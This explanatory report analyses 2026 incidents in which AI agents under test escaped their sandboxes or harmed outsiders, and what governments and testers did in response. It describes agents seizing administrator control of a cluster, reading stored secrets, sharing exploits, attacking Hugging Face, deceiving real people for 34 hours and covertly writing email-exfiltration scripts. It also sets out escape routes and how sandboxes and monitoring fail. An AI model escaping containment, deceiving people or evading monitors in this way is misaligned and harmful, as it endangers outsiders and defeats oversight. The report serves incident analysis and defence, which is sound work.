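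If an incident happens during training, the agencies advise recovering in a way that doesn't reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect later. Unlike a server in an ordinary incident, a model can learn from the response, so a developer that simply penalised it whenever a monitor caught it might teach it to avoid the monitor.

The agencies also want senior leaders to accept the risk before a run starts or resumes. According to the law firm's summary in The National Law Review, one risk assessment can cover several runs. That saves work, but it could repeat AISI's mistake if the assessment stays in force while the models improve. An assessment that expired with each new model or checkpoint would take more work but better suit the recent pace of change.

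None of this is mandatory, and the agencies state that the document is not legal advice. A National Law Review article still expects courts, insurers and customers to use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. A developer that ignored them and then harmed an outsider might find it hard to argue that it had taken proper care. The article warns that keeping model weights, reasoning and rejected commands as evidence may conflict with existing privacy and data-retention rules.

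According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide, perhaps with a separate part for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. It also plans to study how monitoring and logging should change. Participants at the workshop behind these plans warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

### British and Australian advice

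AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October. In it, AISI describes the problems it sees facing frontier AI organisations, the technical practices it thinks they need most urgently and how it will develop these with industry. The paper addresses gaps in both training and evaluation, as Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. AISI's sandboxing toolkit of August 2025 was narrower and concerned the isolation of tests. Developers can choose whether to follow the advice in the new paper.

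Australia's government published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. The guidance applies to tests in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and to tests with reduced safeguards. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its permissions, to use short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. A rehearsal lets staff find out before an attack whether they know how to stop all the machines.

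The Australian guidance also cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, as AISI came close to doing in July.

The guidance is intended for readers including small and medium businesses, large organisations and government, and it covers companies that test AI for use in their own cyber defences. These companies may run capable agents without security staff comparable to those at OpenAI or AISI. As open-weight models improve, more companies will be able to do this without asking a developer for access, and they will not be bound by terms like those Anthropic now sets for its partners.

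### Who must report an incident

Existing laws did not ensure that the public heard about the summer's incidents. California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an 18 September policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. OpenAI did notify European Union authorities. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with each other.

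GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. This could have alerted a government to some of OpenAI's warning signs from May before the attack on Hugging Face. It would also produce many minor reports, and officials would need enough technical staff to pick out the few that matter. Companies might also look less hard for problems they would have to report.

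GovAI suggests encouraging early and candid reports by trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reports. It also wants governments to require independent investigations of serious cases, specify what data developers must keep and make it easier to identify whose agents carried out an attack. In the Hugging Face case, it took days to identify whose agents were responsible.

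Australia's government plans a law requiring companies to report incidents involving rogue agents, according to an ABC News report relayed in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest for the week to 2 October (ASPI, 2026). Companies would have to notify the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency. The government hoped to introduce the legislation before the end of 2026. The same digest notes that OpenAI had apologised for unauthorised access and late notification after a breach of Australian Medicare statistics, and had promised a taskforce to recommend better incident reporting.

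In November the Australian government backed 18 AI safety recommendations, according to Ofonagoro's *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026). Its backing does not yet oblige companies to follow them.

US law doesn't impose a general duty to report such incidents either. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. In their guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to comply with existing cyber reporting laws and to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses.

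The summer's cases show what a 72-hour limit could achieve if it applied to every tester from the moment it found an incident. OpenAI would have met the limit comfortably in the Hugging Face case, because it contacted the victim and published within a day or so of making the connection. Anthropic would have been close to the limit, because it contacted the organisations three days after identifying its first three cases. AISI told OpenAI about its July incident on 3 August, six days after the alert, so it would have missed the limit if the rule had also covered telling the developers of the models involved.

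Such a limit would not have helped with Anthropic's January case, which the company did not discover until August. A reporting duty works only if testers can detect what their agents do, so testers first need live monitoring and preserved logs.

### Government testing in the United States

The US government has also asked developers to submit to more testing. The Trump administration had removed AI security reviews that it considered too burdensome. It began to reconsider after Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly, according to Cybersecurity Dive. New voluntary agreements gave CAISI a role in testing models, and the administration considered making government reviews compulsory. It was not yet clear what standards CAISI would apply.

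By 4 August the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking ability of advanced US models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. In late September leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal risk controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding" but rejected new federal rules, according to ASPI. A bill planned by Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, would go much further by creating an agency to license and audit frontier models and by placing independent auditors inside the companies.

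With more government testing, officials learn more about what models can do and rely less on developers' claims. More testing also means more runs in which a capable agent has hacking tools and reduced safeguards. The White House completed its testing framework about ten weeks before NIST, NSA and CISA published their advice on incidents during such tests. Both the framework and the advice are voluntary, so a developer can take part in the testing scheme without adopting the recommended security practices.

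## Was it growing capability, ordinary mistakes or lack of resources?

Governments mostly advise testers to work more carefully. That advice will prevent most incidents if ordinary mistakes caused the failures of 2026. If models have become too capable to contain, care may only delay the next failure, and testers who lack time and money may not be able to follow the advice. The causes can also combine, because a mistake that is harmless with a weak model may be dangerous with a strong one. One way to separate them is to ask whether a model from 2024 would have caused the same incidents in the same test environments.

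### How the agents reached outsiders

**Access left open by error** is the most common kind of incident. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, from November 2026, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. Anthropic had four and the others had at least one each, so there were at least seven in total. The count exaggerates how common such errors are among testers, since all of them happened in one contractor's tests.

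A 2024 model might have caused some of these incidents. Anthropic's models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and a weaker model could have done the same if it had come across a badly protected company. But in Irregular's tests, agents that acted on the wrong target usually did so after hundreds of steps, and many models before late 2025 lost track of long tasks. Mythos 5 had to open accounts with outside services before it could publish its harmful package, and it kept trying after several attempts failed. A 2024 model would probably have got stuck, but Anthropic can't check this against its own records because it began its cyber evaluations only in February 2025.

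AISI deliberately gave the models an open connection. It had done the same with earlier models and had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people. Since the models had improved but the connection hadn't changed, this suggests that capability made the difference. The comparison is imperfect because one of the two ranges in the July evaluation was new and some of the prompts contained errors. Still, a 2024 model would almost certainly not have kept up a deception for 34 hours.

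OpenAI's agents escaped isolation through flaws in the package server that its manufacturer did not know about, and they found a new one about a day after testing resumed. A 2024 model would almost certainly not have escaped, since models scored near zero on Irregular's hard tasks until mid-2025. It might have managed the first step of the attack on Hugging Face, which was to use credentials people had left exposed online, but only with internet access.

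Greater capability was therefore probably necessary for the incidents at OpenAI and AISI, and for some of those in Irregular's tests, but it may not have been enough by itself.

### The argument from capability

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that people will struggle to contain anything far more intelligent than they are. The designer of a sandbox has to foresee every way out, and a more capable agent may find one the designer missed. Chan thinks earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring help but do not solve this problem.

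Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has a similar concern about AI in general. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, he asks how people can keep power over entities more powerful than themselves. He says OpenAI has already lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure".

OpenAI's technical report gives some support for this. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of the company's computing clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI also found that the longer agents were allowed to work, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the message board. Testers need large token budgets to measure what recent models can do, but these budgets also give agents more time to look for a way out of the sandbox.

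Chan's argument applies best to a model much smarter than the people who contain it, and it is doubtful that the July models were. Their advantage came partly from numbers. Suppose that each run has a chance u of finding a way out and that the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is:

1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

If u is one in 10,000 and a developer launches 20,000 agents, the result is about 86%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, and any agent that found something useful could share it with the others. A developer testing on that scale needs containment that holds against the rare agent that gets lucky, as well as the typical one.

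Some barriers also don't require defenders to outwit the model. An intelligent agent may find a flaw in a network filter, but it can't use a network connection if the sandbox has none. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a public scheme that rates each layer of a sandbox from 0 to 4. A layer scores 0 if nothing enforces it, 2 if software enforces it but an operator could change the settings, and 4 if the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox.

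Testers need some channels to install software, send the agent its instructions and collect the results. OpenAI's package server was one of these channels, and the agents got out through it. Testers can reduce the number of channels, but they can't run a useful test without any.

Capability also does not determine whether an agent will attack. In AISI's simulations, Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. On 18 November it disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that training the model to resist hidden instructions caused this. If so, the behaviour is not explained by greater capability or a weaker sandbox.

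### The argument from ordinary mistakes

Coder's chief executive argues that many sandboxes are poorly built and that the Hugging Face incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. He rates OpenAI's network barrier at about 2 out of 4 and its protection of credentials at 0 or 1. These ratings are rough because he relied on public disclosures, which did not describe some layers. AISI had already warned about the general danger of weak sandboxes in a benchmark it published in March 2026.

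The evidence for ordinary mistakes is strongest in Irregular's tests. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure. He told the Bloomberg Tech event in London that staff had not set up the isolation as intended, and that the models had not subverted it. He called the repair "actually very straightforward" and said it took less than a day. If he is right, Irregular could have prevented these incidents without new technology.

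Lahav has disclosed few technical details, so outsiders can't confirm how simple the error was. He also has a commercial reason to blame a mistake his company has fixed rather than a problem it can't fix. However, his account matches Anthropic's. Anthropic says the two companies could have checked every route to the internet before the tests, watched the logs live and reviewed the transcripts and network records more thoroughly. A competent security audit would check whether a test that is supposed to be offline has an open connection.

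AISI's open connection is harder to call an ordinary mistake, because AISI had chosen it. An audit would have caught the problem only if the auditors had questioned that choice.

OpenAI made some ordinary mistakes. Its agents shared a login, and staff let a run continue after an alert in June. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage, and used it to regain administrator access. Agents also exploited a publicly known flaw in a machine's operating system. The flaw was recent, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was unusually slow to fix it.

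An audit would probably not have found the unknown flaws in the package server, but it might have shown that too much depended on this one server.

OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This suggests that better procedures could have stopped the attack even after the agents had left the sandbox. But OpenAI improved its detection after studying this incident, and a known attack is easier to recognise than a new one.

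### How greater capability makes old mistakes more costly

A simple model shows how mistakes and capability interact:

E = n · g · u

The expected number of incidents is the number of test runs, multiplied by the share of runs with a serious gap in their isolation, multiplied by the chance that an agent uses such a gap to harm an outsider. Suppose a tester carries out 100,000 runs and 1% of them have a gap. If agents use one gap in 10,000, the tester should expect 0.1 incidents. If more capable agents use one in 1,000, the tester should expect one incident.

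The tester is as careful as before, but incidents are ten times as frequent. To return to the old rate, it would have to cut the share of runs with a gap from 1% to 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and u also depends on how well the developer has trained the model to respect limits. The example illustrates why a tester can correctly blame a simple mistake and still face a growing problem. Removing the gap prevents the incident in either case, but a standard of care that was good enough for earlier models may not be good enough now.

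If growing capability caused the incidents, they should continue after testers fix the obvious errors, whereas they should become rare if ordinary mistakes were the cause. The 2026 cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because most of them happened before the fixes.

### How long the failures went unnoticed

The table shows how long the tester took to detect each event and how long after detection it was publicly disclosed. It gives a range where only the month of an event or its detection is known.

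| Case | Access | Event to detection | Detection to disclosure | What led to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internet access during training, 26 May | Isolation breached | Around the same time | About 92 days | Observation by an internal team |
| OpenAI, takeover of the package server, 26 June | Isolation breached | 1 day to an alert; 9 days to discover its extent | 60 days from the alert | A monitoring tool, then an outage |
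| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face, from 11 July | Isolation breached | 9 days | 1 day | An alert about other agents |
| Anthropic, first three cases, from April | Left open by error | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 6 days | A search of old transcripts |
| Anthropic, fourth case, January | Left open by error | 6 to 8 months | 9 to 39 days | Preparation of transcripts for METR |
| AISI, from 25 July | Granted on purpose | 3 days | 7 days | General network monitoring |

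Anthropic took the longest to detect its incidents. It believed the tests had no internet connection, so it had no obvious reason to look for attacks on outsiders, and the evidence was in its own transcripts for months. These delays support the view that ordinary mistakes were to blame, because finding the incidents required a search rather than a new way to detect unusually clever behaviour.

OpenAI's main delay was between noticing a problem and acting on it. It did not start removing the shared login from new runs until 5 July, about 40 days after an internal team saw agents reach the internet. The public learned of the May and June events from the technical report of 26 August. Had OpenAI told other testers in June, Anthropic might have searched its transcripts a month earlier, and AISI might have reconsidered its open connection before starting the July evaluation.

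On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but staff only began to stop the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets and took control of a machine outside their container. OpenAI's new deadlines for alerts and pauses address such delays, but they would not have helped Anthropic, which had no alert to respond to.

AISI was the fastest of the three to detect harmful activity against outsiders that its own test had caused, but it took three days, which was long enough for an agent to contact several people. The comparison also favours AISI because its agent happened to use a conspicuous route, and the table includes only incidents that someone has found.

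### Time, money and access

Outside testers have good reason to complain about their resources. Some told Axios, in the article that quotes Chan, that they had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and they reach the developer's usage limit before they can run a thorough evaluation.

Tests are also becoming more expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, based on serious unpublished vulnerabilities. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy the vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, buying 41 vulnerabilities, the number in ExploitBench, would cost about $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran a model on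 them.

One frontier developer dismissed this problem, telling Canal that its model could search the open internet for new vulnerabilities. That would save the tester money by shifting the risk to the owners of the systems the model examined. This is the clearest example of how cost could lead to an unsafe test, although none of the published incidents is known to have started this way.

Testers also depend on the goodwill of developers, who give them access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan said. He attributes short testing periods and limited access to this dependence. It may also make testers hesitate to delay a launch or refuse a test they consider unsafe.

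However, the organisations behind the incidents were not short of money. OpenAI and Anthropic control their own testing schedules. AISI is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates leading models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Bloomberg reports that Irregular raised $80 million. The testers who complained about limited access could run fewer tests, so they had less opportunity to cause an incident.

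Time pressure is a better explanation than lack of money, and Lahav cites it. Developers expected results from Irregular within two or three days. Hurry can explain why staff forgot to check for an open connection, but two or three days would have been enough time to do it. After the incidents, Anthropic moved engineers to security work and OpenAI accepted delays to its research. Both companies had the resources to improve security earlier but had given other work a higher priority.

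Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that testing just before release comes too late. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote, because a model can cause harm during training or internal tests. In May, OpenAI's agents misused other people's credentials during training. Testing during training would require secure environments of its own and more time and access for outside testers.

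### AISI's lost and restored access

In autumn 2026, AISI's access to new models also depended on the goodwill of the US government. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports, citing Politico, that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI. A US official said that the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems first. According to ITPro, the request covered models that the companies launched on 22 September, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. AISI had also not had access to Mythos 5.1 earlier that month.

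The Trump administration then reversed its request, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported, citing The Telegraph. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. Later that month AISI published results for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, telling Bloomberg that a country that relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI has money and skilled staff, but a decision in Washington can still cut off its access to the models it needs to study.

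The interruption came after AISI's July incident, so it can't have contributed to it, but it could contribute to a later one. If AISI misses one or two generations of models, the next model it tests may be much stronger, while its isolation is still based on what it learned from an older one. AISI would then have to estimate the new model's strength from the developer's claims or public results.

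### How often testers need to review their rules

AISI concluded from its incident that "no organisation's defences remain sufficient indefinitely". The measured trend gives a rough idea of how quickly a set of rules becomes outdated. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every D months, then R months after a review it will have grown by a factor of:

G = 2^(R/D)

The table applies this to AISI's two published doubling times and to a shorter one, about 2.94 months, implied by its tests with larger token budgets. The last column is only illustrative because it is based on two figures that cover different periods.

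| Months since last review | D = 8 months | D = 4.7 months | D = 2.94 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 4.1 times |
| 12 | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 17 times |

A tester can also decide how much growth to accept and solve for the interval:

R = D · log₂ G

If the horizon doubles every eight months, an organisation would need a review a little under every five months to limit growth between reviews to 50%. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the organisation would need one about every 2.7 months. Anthropic's fourth case went undetected for roughly seven months, during which the horizon would have grown about 2.8-fold at the faster rate. By the time Anthropic learned of the fault, it was therefore using much stronger models than the one that had exploited it.

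Reviewing rules on a fixed schedule is not enough, because models do not improve smoothly. The two spring models rose well above the trend within weeks of each other, so rules reviewed in March would have been out of date by May. Reviews also have little value if nobody has the authority to stop a test. By the end of July, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed enough to prompt an immediate review at any testing organisation, whatever its schedule.

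### Why a longer horizon is not a greater power to escape

A horizon that is 5.9 times as long does not make an escape 5.9 times as likely. AISI's timed tasks all have solutions, and its published analysis includes only those that at least one model has solved. But a sandbox may have no weakness that an agent can reach, and then more skill and time will not help the agent escape. If the agent already has an open connection, it has no barrier to get past.

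The curve used to measure horizons shows the difference. Take a model that succeeds half the time at one-hour tasks, and suppose that each doubling of task length halves its odds of success. If its horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year and escaping resembles an ordinary hacking task, its chances change as follows:

| Work that an escape would take a human expert | Chance now | Chance a year later |
|---|---|---|
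| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 10 hours | 9% | 37% |
| No escape possible | 0% | 0% |

Growing capability matters most for the sandbox in the middle row, which is hard but possible to break. Even the 9% chance would be far too high for a tester with thousands of runs. The tester also does not know which row describes its own sandbox, because it may have an undiscovered flaw that puts it in the first row.

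The escape may also require skills that the timed tasks barely test, such as avoiding detection, at which GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor. A sandbox with good live monitoring might therefore remain effective for longer than the horizon suggests. An agent's ability to escape also matters only if it tries to, and none tried in AISI's July evaluation.

Finally, the horizon measures only the attacker's ability. Testers can repair their sandboxes, remove connections and use the same models to search for weaknesses, so the gap between the models' abilities and the testers' security can shrink while the horizon grows. Testers can use the growth rate to decide how soon to test their isolation again, but they can learn how strong it is only by testing it.
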